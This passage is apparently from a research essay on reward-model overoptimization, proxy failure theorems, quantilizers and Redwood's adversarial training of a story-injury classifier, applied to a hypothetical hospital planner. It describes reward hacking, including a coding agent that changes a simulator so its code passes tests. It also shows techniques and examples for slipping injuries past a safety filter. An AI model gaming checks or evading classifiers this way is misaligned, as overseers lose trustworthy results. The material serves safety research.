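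The rule also doesn't explain why gold scores fall. An ideal learner in this theory would give the average reward μ to every answer it had no information about, so a stronger search would do no harm on average. A neural network instead extrapolates and gives some unfamiliar answers scores that are far too high, and a strong search tends to find those answers.

### Training without a separate reward model

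Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. They train the language model itself to give more probability than it did at the start to the answers people preferred, and less to the ones they rejected. With no proxy to exploit, one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They used three such algorithms to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Models with loose limits on divergence did best after only a quarter of one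 pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a curve of the form used for best-of-n had a similar error. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the problem with a small example. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one that prefers A to B and one that prefers B to A. The model fits these data best when it gives A and B equal probability. It can do this by giving each 50%, or by giving all the probability to C, which nobody has rated. Real datasets leave almost every possible answer unrated, so training can shift probability onto those answers.

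They also checked how often each trained model's implied preferences agreed with people's choices. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with summary quality. Developers of a boundary classifier would face the same difficulty if they chose among versions by test accuracy alone.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Reinforcement learning usually guards against overoptimization with a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average score minus λ times the model's divergence from its starting point, so a large λ keeps the model close to that point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. Adding a penalty was much like stopping training early. The model settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and the peak gold score didn't rise. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their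 training settings.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weak KL penalty is dangerous. Training with a penalty of weight λ ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the proxy scores an answer 2 points too high, that answer becomes e^(2/λ) times as likely relative to correctly scored ones. This factor is about 7 when λ is 1, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.2. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, but a KL penalty sets no such fixed limit because it restrains only the average divergence.

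In their experiments, best-of-n also came close to the highest average score possible at each divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of it. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

A developer could also stop the search near the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection by an imperfect proxy must eventually make results worse, and offers a method, HedgeTune, for choosing how strongly to select. But finding the peak, even roughly, requires measurements of true quality.

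Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model before each of k equal stages. If each stage follows the same curve, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives an extra gain of βd·log k. Two stages add 0.69βd, and doubling to four adds only the same amount again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

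### Ensembles and shared errors

If different reward models make different mistakes, a search that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In one experiment, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Optimizing the mean then led to overoptimization, but optimizing either of the other two did not, even with 12,500 draws. In reinforcement learning, those two also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

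Their labels came from a gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used labels from people in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Optimization made the disagreements worse. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds resisted overoptimization better than ensembles that shared one, but neither kind eliminated it. Because all the members of an ensemble had the same weakness, language models trained for accurate summaries learned to write very short ones, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

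Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If J judges have equally large errors, and ρ is the average correlation between them, then averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In one of their experiments, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

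They also prove that, if errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overstates an answer's quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average, apart from any constant offset. Here v is a cap on the spread of the averaged error, equal to its variance in the normal case. Dividing v by 1.5 lets log n grow by half before the limit returns to its one-judge level. With four such judges, the limit at about 32,000 draws would therefore be the same as with one judge at 1,000. This is a useful improvement, but a planner with a larger computer could cancel it by making more draws.

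Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If they all overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues that averaging many reward models approaches the ideal result doesn't cover shared errors either, because it assumes that the models' errors average out to zero.

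Recent experiments are consistent with the theory. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and used judges to choose among its answers. Choosing by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge's score. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean, though the language model was so weak that there was little room for improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model against four evaluators from different model families. That model still seemed to find strategies that worked on all four.

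### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A cautious ensemble is one form of pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score when its true quality is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such a reduction from a single principle by replacing each score with a probability distribution over possible scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the rule of taking the ensemble's lowest score to Direct Preference Optimization.

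Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers using only one reward model. They train a smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. They test the method on problems with known correct answers, so the gold standard is correctness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

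| Chosen by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses on school mathematics, which supplied its training data. On the other two sets of problems, ignoring the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by the reward model's score reduced accuracy almost to zero at n = 512, and combining the score with the penalty prevented only part of that drop.

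In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 for one problem was long, detailed and wrong, and it ignored the required format. After the penalty, it ranked 996th. The penalty would presumably have been smaller for a wrong answer in the usual format, because the second network measures how typical an answer is, not whether it is correct.

### From a maximized score to a threshold

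These experiments would be fairly direct evidence of what to expect if developers trained a planner to maximize a boundary classifier's score, or subtracted a penalty based on that score from the planner's reward. They are less direct evidence if the score only has to pass a threshold, because the pressure on the classifier then comes from the planner's search for a high task payoff, which the formulas for R don't describe.

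The right experiment would keep the threshold fixed, strengthen the search for payoff, and count the real violations among the winning plans. None of these studies did this, so neither the values of α and β nor the minimum of 2,000 comparisons applies here. There may also be no safe peak to stop at, since the chance of a violation in the worked example rises with every increase in n.

Average reward is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose a stronger search improves ordinary plans by 0.5 points but raises the chance of a violation from one in a million to one in a thousand, and each violation lowers the reward by 100 points. The average still rises by 0.4, because the extra violations lower it by only 0.1. On a graph of average gold reward, the search would appear well short of its peak, even though violations had become a thousand times as common.

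In most of these experiments, the gold standard is itself a model. When Gao and colleagues used the proxy to select the best of 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the top-scoring answer was about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. By the experiment's measure, the strongest search had found the best answer, but most people would say the answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't count errors that the proxy and the gold model share, so it may understate the damage. Human labels would not entirely solve this for boundaries, since a person reading about a signed form may not know that the patient signed under pressure.

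The findings about shared errors carry over much better, because they concern what networks learn from the same data, whether or not anyone maximizes the score. Five boundary classifiers could have nearly equal test accuracy and still disagree about the plans that a strong search finds. Rejecting any plan that at least one of them rejects would then help. But if the training examples never include a patient who signs a form without reading it, all five might accept the vaccination under anaesthetic, and their agreement would not be evidence that it is harmless. A penalty for unfamiliar plans might also miss it, since operations, admission forms and vaccinations are all routine in a hospital.

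The data part of Aouad and colleagues' proof also has a counterpart for constraints. A very cautious classifier might accept only plans that its labelled examples show to be harmless. If there are m such plans, and their payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the planner can gain at most about σ√(2 log m) over an average plan. Doubling that limit means raising m to the fourth power, for example from a thousand plans to a trillion. Nobody can label that many, so developers who want better plans will be tempted to use the classifier on plans far from its examples, where its mistakes are hardest to predict.

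## Theorems on optimizing a fixed, imperfect objective

The experiments on reward models measured how particular proxies fail under particular searches, whereas a theorem can cover every proxy of a given kind, including boundary classifiers that nobody has trained yet. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and the assumptions of the broadest theorem about fixed objectives exclude most of what a trained classifier does.

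### How much a safe objective must convey

A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line with two reference values. The baseline value V∅ is what people get if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, it could be the value of a world filled with random blocks. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

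V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Here η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the benefits of human activity that the system undoes. In a small example from the paper, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that undoes half the benefits scores 3.9.

In March 2026, the same three researchers proved that a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, on average, unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their example is a coding agent that has to reduce power outages. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

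The theorem uses five quantities:

- The true reward r* is how much people value each outcome. An outcome is the whole future record of what the system observes, so it can include how a patient came to sign a form.
- The proxy reward r̂ is the objective that designers write or train before the system learns how its environment works.
- The information I(r* ; r̂) is how much someone who is uncertain about r* would learn from r̂.
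- The contemporary level V₀ is the average true reward of the best policy that designers could choose without specific knowledge of the rewards or the environment. For a hospital, this is roughly what ordinary routines achieve.
- The uninformed level Vᵤ is the average true reward when a very capable system optimizes an objective that carries no information about r*.

In a complicated world, Vᵤ can be far below V₀. Let T be a safety threshold between them, with performance below T counting as a catastrophe. To reach T, the proxy must satisfy

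I(r* ; r̂) ≥ (1/a) · KL( T ‖ Vᵤ + σᵤ/2 )

The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with the two probabilities shown. σᵤ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the uninformed level. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried. The attainability a is the largest of these average chances.

The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is either safe or unsafe and the world allows only one outcome in L:

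1. Sort all outcomes at random into L boxes. The system can attain the outcomes in one box only, and the designers don't know which box that will be.
2. The system finds out which box it is and picks the outcome there with the highest proxy reward.
3. To be safe 90% of the time, the proxy's favourite outcome must therefore be safe in about 90% of the boxes, even though a random outcome is almost never safe.
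4. If one outcome in a million is safe, this takes at least KL(0.9 ‖ 0.000001), or about 12 nats of information, per box.
5. The rewards in different boxes are independent, so information about one box doesn't help with another. The proxy needs at least 12L nats in total.

With a billion boxes, that comes to about 2 gigabytes, which is large for a list of rules but smaller than many neural networks. The March paper suggests that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes. However, the proof counts only the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, which takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. That is plausible for random arrangements of blocks in Minecraft, almost none of which contain a city, but less clear for patients' boundaries, since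 a planner can leave most of them intact by doing nothing.

### The assumptions applied to a boundary constraint

The theorem still applies if designers use the classifier as a constraint, because they can turn any constraint into a proxy reward by giving accepted outcomes their task payoff and rejected outcomes a very low score.

The assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent fits much worse, because a classifier is useful for its ability to generalize. Someone who learns that injecting a sleeping patient is a violation also learns something about sedated patients, and a classifier built on a language model starts with a great deal of information from human-written text. If rewards were independent, nobody could learn anything about one outcome from another, so a million yes-or-no labels would supply at most a million bits, while the example above needs about 17 billion.

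The March paper therefore includes a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into known groups. Learning the reward of one outcome reveals the rewards of its whole group but nothing about other groups. The bound has the same form, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. The paper argues that knowing the groups barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which would make a group no easier to attain than one of its members.

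This seems doubtful for boundaries. One natural group is "staff touch no patient without consent", which contains very many different outcomes, and a capable planner could nearly always bring about one of them. If so, a is close to 1 and the bound falls from 12 billion nats to about 12. The theorem then no longer rules out a classifier of ordinary size, though 12 nats may still not be enough, since a planner may prefer an accepted violation with a higher payoff.

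The theorem also assumes that what the system can attain is unrelated to what people value. But in a real hospital, people have spent decades making the acceptable options easy to carry out, with clinics, appointment systems and consent forms. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that the present state of the world contains information about human preferences. An objective might then need to supply less information than the theorem requires.

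In an early version of the March paper, they defined a catastrophe relative to the performance of a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. For example, if an unrelated goal would leave most patients alone, Vᵤ would be high and the bound would be weak.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only catastrophes, and many violations are much smaller. Suppose the planner vaccinates fifty patients while they are under anaesthetic and honestly persuades thousands of others to get vaccinated. Its average performance may well be above the baseline value, because the benefits outweigh the violations. A planner could therefore satisfy every condition for avoiding catastrophe and still regularly violate people's boundaries.

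### A bad proxy close to every good objective

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, drop the assumption about independent rewards and seek a weaker result. They suppose that training guarantees a certain accuracy, and ask whether any objective with that accuracy would still be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization pushes human value to its minimum whichever optimizer is used.

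In the simplest example from Cross and colleagues, an AI system controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, making only one turn at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one turns, and making both turn, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three settings but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only one state, yet a system that maximizes it will crash the trains. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings, and one error among them can have the same effect. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, the only accuracy requirement that excludes every catastrophic proxy is complete agreement.

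A second theorem is more favourable to constraints. If people consider many states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them, since an optimizer might otherwise settle on one. If people cared only about intact boundaries, every intact state would be perfect, and a reasonably accurate classifier could not be wrong about all of them. But the hospital also wants vaccinations. Suppose a plan's true value is its vaccination rate if it violates no boundary and zero otherwise, and no plan vaccinates everyone. Then no plan is perfect, and accepting one violating plan with the highest vaccination rate is enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

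Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world described by continuous quantities, a catastrophic proxy exists at every level of accuracy short of perfection. Roughly, the proxy is the human value function with a spike added at its worst state. They can make the spike so thin that a random test will almost certainly miss it.

In many dimensions, a spike can be wide and still be rare. Suppose 500 features each range from 0 to 1, and test states are spread evenly. A region that covers 97.3% of the range of every feature contains only 0.973⁵⁰⁰ of the test states, or about one in a million. A classifier's blind spot could therefore be broad along every feature and still have almost no effect on its test accuracy.

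Their last theorem concerns objectives that include everything people care about but weigh it differently than people do. A restaurant system's objective might include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet optimizing it could eliminate satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A hospital would run the same risk if it subtracted a penalty for violations from the planner's payoff. A hard constraint doesn't require choosing the size of a penalty, but the classifier can still be wrong about what counts as a violation.

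### Light and heavy tails

None of these results establishes how quickly a proxy stops being useful as the search gets stronger, which depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- Light tail: if the error follows the same normal distribution, this is regressional Goodhart with equal variances, so a plan's average true value is half its score, whether the score is 10 or 100.
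- Heavy tail: if the probability density of an error of size x falls only as 1/x⁴, a plan with a score of 10 has an average true value of about 0.4, and one with a score of 100 has an average of about 0.04.

If errors in the score are light-tailed, a plan with an extreme score is most likely both fairly good and fairly overrated. If they are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from an exceptionally good plan, so the search selects for error.

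In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error X heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually returns the average true value to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

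A high correlation between score and true value gives little protection when the errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options could be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, their rough formula allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

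They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past content changes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 randomly chosen algorithms, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The algorithm with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best true score was 56,539. The model is very simple, but a boundary classifier might make the same kind of error about persuasion.

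A KL penalty can also fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model produces one answer with a probability of one in a trillion, and the proxy overrates that answer by a million points. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average score but less than 0.0002 nats to the divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence.

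Their tests of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, suggest that present reward models are safer than this, because the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found an answer that would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points if the language model gave it 1% of the time, which would take 13 nats of KL divergence. The search couldn't cover every possible answer, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

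Yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value, whereas the favourable theorem assumes they are independent of it. In their counterexample, true values again follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true value except between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. Even so, almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre options, because a large error is much more common than an exceptional true value.

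El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case of dependence between error and true value. Errors again average zero at every true value, but they have the heaviest tails for the worst options. Selecting for high scores then drives the average true value down without limit. A boundary classifier could resemble this case if its scores were most erratic for the strangest and most invasive plans, which are also the least like its training examples.

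A classifier whose score must lie between 0 and 1 has bounded errors, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. But the planner maximizes the payoff, and payoffs such as trading profits can be heavy-tailed. If an accepted plan could earn a thousand times the usual profit by deceiving customers, even a very rare false acceptance might determine which plan the planner chooses.

### Goldilocks' law

The March 2026 paper has a second, more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. For any limit, however small, on how much information an objective can carry about what people want, some objective within that limit improves on the contemporary level if the system optimizes it gently enough. This requires only that the best policies available without specific information sometimes differ in true value.

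The system begins with equal probabilities for these default policies and adjusts them as ideal training with a KL penalty would. Here λ stands for the optimization pressure and equals 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. For the proof, the researchers take as the proxy

r̂ = k·r* + random noise

where k is a small positive number. The smaller k is, the less the proxy reveals about r*. At λ = 0, performance rises with λ at a rate of k times the average variance in true value among the default policies. Under very light pressure, the noise raises the probabilities of good and bad policies equally often, so its effects cancel out and only the small signal k·r* makes a difference. Under strong pressure, the system settles on whichever policy has the highest proxy reward, and the noise may be what put it there.

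For the hospital, the default policies might be letters, evening clinics and paid taxis. Slightly favouring whichever looks best would probably do some good, even if the estimates were poor. But the law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. If a trained classifier systematically preferred plans that keep patients quiet and uninformed, even weak optimization could make things worse.

It also doesn't establish how much optimization pressure is too much. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know this in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization. They find it plausible that strong optimization will by default turn a proxy against its developers' intentions. The theorems on tails don't establish this, because they give opposite results for different kinds of error. But developers who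 don't know which kind of error their proxy has can't rely on the favourable result, so the case for a limit doesn't depend on that claim being true.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) Her motivating example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works in four steps:

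1. Start from a trusted distribution P over plans, such as the plans that hospital staff would ordinarily propose.
2. Rank the plans by expected payoff.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by probability under P.
4. Choose one of these plans at random, with the same relative probabilities as in P.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal version in which plans tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their probability under P.

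The safety guarantee takes one line. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If h(x) is the harm from plan x, and h is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The reason is the same as for best-of-n, which can raise the rate of a harm to at most n times its base rate.

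Quantilizing lowers the payoff. In the earlier example, where one in 100,000 accepted plans is a violation, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% chooses a violation about once in a thousand times, almost exactly at the limit, and its average payoff is about 2.7. The best safe plan in a million is worth 4.9 on average, but a planner that searches that many usually chooses a violation. A faster computer doesn't make the quantilizer more dangerous, because q stays the same, but it doesn't make the quantilizer much more useful either.

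*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports a small test on a grid of 25 squares. Up to four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Two standard learning agents could not overcome the faulty reward, but quantilizing helped. The faulty square's displayed reward was only slightly higher than that of the good squares, so an agent that accepted any high-reward square gave up little displayed reward.

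The guarantee is only as good as P. *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. It adds that if the unmentioned part of the reward can only be harmful, a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. Hospital staff are fairly close to such a teacher, since they rarely vaccinate people in their sleep. But developers would have to learn P from records or train a model to imitate the staff. If the model proposed violations ten times as often as the staff do, the limit on harm would be ten times as high. Staff may also routinely commit some violations that are missing from the records, such as pressing confused patients to sign.

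A narrow P is safer but contains few plans better than what the hospital already does. In a new epidemic, the staff's ordinary plans may include none that work. A broad P, such as everything a language model might suggest, includes more good plans and more violations. Running the boundary classifier first would help, because the factor 1/q would then multiply the harm only among accepted plans.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a planner makes six decisions and quantilizes each one separately at q = 0.1, it could make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was without quantilizing. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but then the planner can't respond to events unless its plans already include the responses.

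### Whether training would produce the bad proxy

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the one in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict accuracy requirement. Their result also concerns what happens as optimization increases without limit, and a weaker search might never reach the spike.

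The March theorem is more informative about likelihood because it limits the average performance of every proxy that carries too little information. But it assumes that nothing generalizes beyond a known group of outcomes, so its average applies to a world in which training on examples would hardly work. The other result allows any pattern of errors without giving the likelihood of each, so neither result shows how likely those patterns are when training on examples does work.

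Filling the gap requires knowing how probable each possible classifier is after training. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. A rule with a single exception at the worst possible state takes longer to describe than the rule alone, so this tendency should make their spike unlikely. But they warn that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and that a suitable language can make any particular function look probable.

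A preference for simplicity might not protect patients anyway. If patients resist in all the labelled violations and in none of the harmless examples, the rule "a violation is something the patient resists" fits the data perfectly and is simpler than any rule about consent. The preference would then favour that rule, which accepts the vaccination under anaesthetic because the patient doesn't resist.

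## A classifier trained to detect injuries in stories

The theorems don't show which mistakes a classifier makes after people have trained it on examples. The closest experiment on something like a boundary violation is about injuries in fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a model to judge whether anyone is injured in the next sentence of a story. They wanted to see whether an AI system could learn to avoid one kind of disaster almost without exception.

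Most injuries breach the boundary of a body, so injury and boundary violation overlap a good deal. Injury is probably easier to learn, because its labelling rules mention only damage, not consent. An operation the patient agreed to would presumably count as an injury, while the vaccination under anaesthetic might be too slight to count.

### Labels and the filter

The system received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed a sentence, and the classifier estimated the probability that it contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and the language model proposed another, up to 100 times.

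A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or cut to a living person or animal. Illness, death, and news that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed also counted.

The training set had 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team used hand-written rules to find likely ones, for example by searching for the word "sliced" in passages that mention a weapon but no food. About a tenth of the snippets were injurious.

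Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the team treated "Unsure" as an injury during training to make the classifier cautious. Developers of a boundary classifier could likewise treat disputed cases, such as advertising, as violations. But this helps only when the labeller notices that something is doubtful. A labeller who reads about a signed admission form and misses the line about vaccination will confidently answer "No".

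### A strict threshold and its price

A classifier that rejects everything never misses an injury, so Ziegler and colleagues had to measure how much filtering reduced the quality of the writing. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the strictest threshold at which they could be fairly sure that people would still prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. At that threshold, the filter rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, by the classifier's estimate.

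They then tested the classifier on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Even before adversarial training, it missed only two injuries. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but this did not measurably reduce quality. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.3% of the time (± 0.7 points).

Such a high rate of false rejections reduced quality so little because a story can usually continue in many equally good ways. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) asked about this measure of quality. Ziegler thought it better than the rate of false rejections because it reflects how well the system still does its job. He conceded that judging a single sentence may be "easy mode", and expected a whole story written this way to become rather boring.

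The filter rejected all 100 attempts for some openings. Several of those openings left a character falling or under attack, so an injury was the obvious continuation, but one version of the classifier also rejected every continuation of a potion recipe.

A strict threshold could be a much bigger problem for a hospital. Vaccinating people involves needles, so a classifier that rejects anything resembling an assault might reject the useful plans and pass the ones that do nothing. Ziegler and colleagues say that much of their reliability came from being able to set such a strict threshold, and that other tasks may not allow it.

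### Three rounds of attack

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training it on them. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries and had to get the classifier's score, which they could see, below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets to produce many more. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

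The three rounds added 18,910 examples. The team removed the same number of ordinary snippets so any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount. They then timed contractors trying to get injuries past the strict threshold.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
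| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier missed fewer than one injury in a thousand, but a person could still find an error in under an hour. At 3 injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences, someone checking at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to expect one injury. That would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds per sentence, while a contractor using the tool needed 13 minutes to find one.

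Adversarial training doubled the search times but had no measurable effect on the error rate for ordinary stories. Each version had only two or three misses, so even a real halving of the error rate would have looked like chance. The doubling is less certain for searches without the tool, where the average of 44 minutes has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67.

The earlier versions of the classifier also misclassified most of the snippets that the final version got wrong. Training therefore seems to have fixed some errors without introducing many new ones, which is encouraging for further rounds. Still, if training doubles the time needed to find an error, a planner could offset that by searching for twice as long.

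### Disputed injuries and plain errors

Some misses might only be disagreements about what counts as an injury. The four versions of the classifier (the original and one after each round) missed a total of four different snippets in the ordinary test set. The researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. In it, a character reflects that she won't die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." The original classifier missed that snippet, but the final version caught it.

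The final version's two misses are less clear cases of injury. In one, somebody tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. The other mentions a person's "past life", which presumably means that the person has died.

Labellers also disagreed about 391 of the test snippets. A more trusted labeller settled these cases, but the labels are still not reliable enough to support a score as precise as the final version's two misses in 2,447. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels, the test also had no "Unsure" option, so labellers had to decide borderline cases one way or the other.

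Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the snippets that contractors wrote to fool the classifier, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. This was partly because contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, which tended to produce borderline cases. In a typical snippet that fooled the final version, one character remarks that another made it look easy yesterday, and the context implies that "it" was slitting someone's throat.

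An injury can also be hidden without being disputable. In one snippet, John promises to send Sara a message about the weather if he wounds a certain man. In the continuation, he texts her that it will snow. A careful reader knows that the man is hurt, although the continuation contains no violence. An early version of the classifier accepted this continuation.

The classifier also missed obvious injuries. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers found a passage that the classifier accepted, in which two people are talking quietly about a garden when the man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, "though not before suggesting the use of camouflaged ships" and several other military measures. The contractors had found mostly indirect injuries, partly because they used different tactics, so their results understated how badly the classifier could fail.

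Astral Codex Ten's essay *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents the project as a test of whether an AI system can learn where a human category ends, and whether that takes a few examples or millions. But the exploding heart is clearly an injury. A classifier can be right about nearly all the difficult cases in a random sample and still get cases wrong that are obvious to everyone.

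If a search found an equally blatant boundary violation, developers could label it and train on it. Disputed cases are harder to fix. People would probably disagree about consent more often than about bruises, and a planner that stays near the edge of what counts as a violation would keep producing plans that nobody can label with confidence.

### Redwood's reassessment

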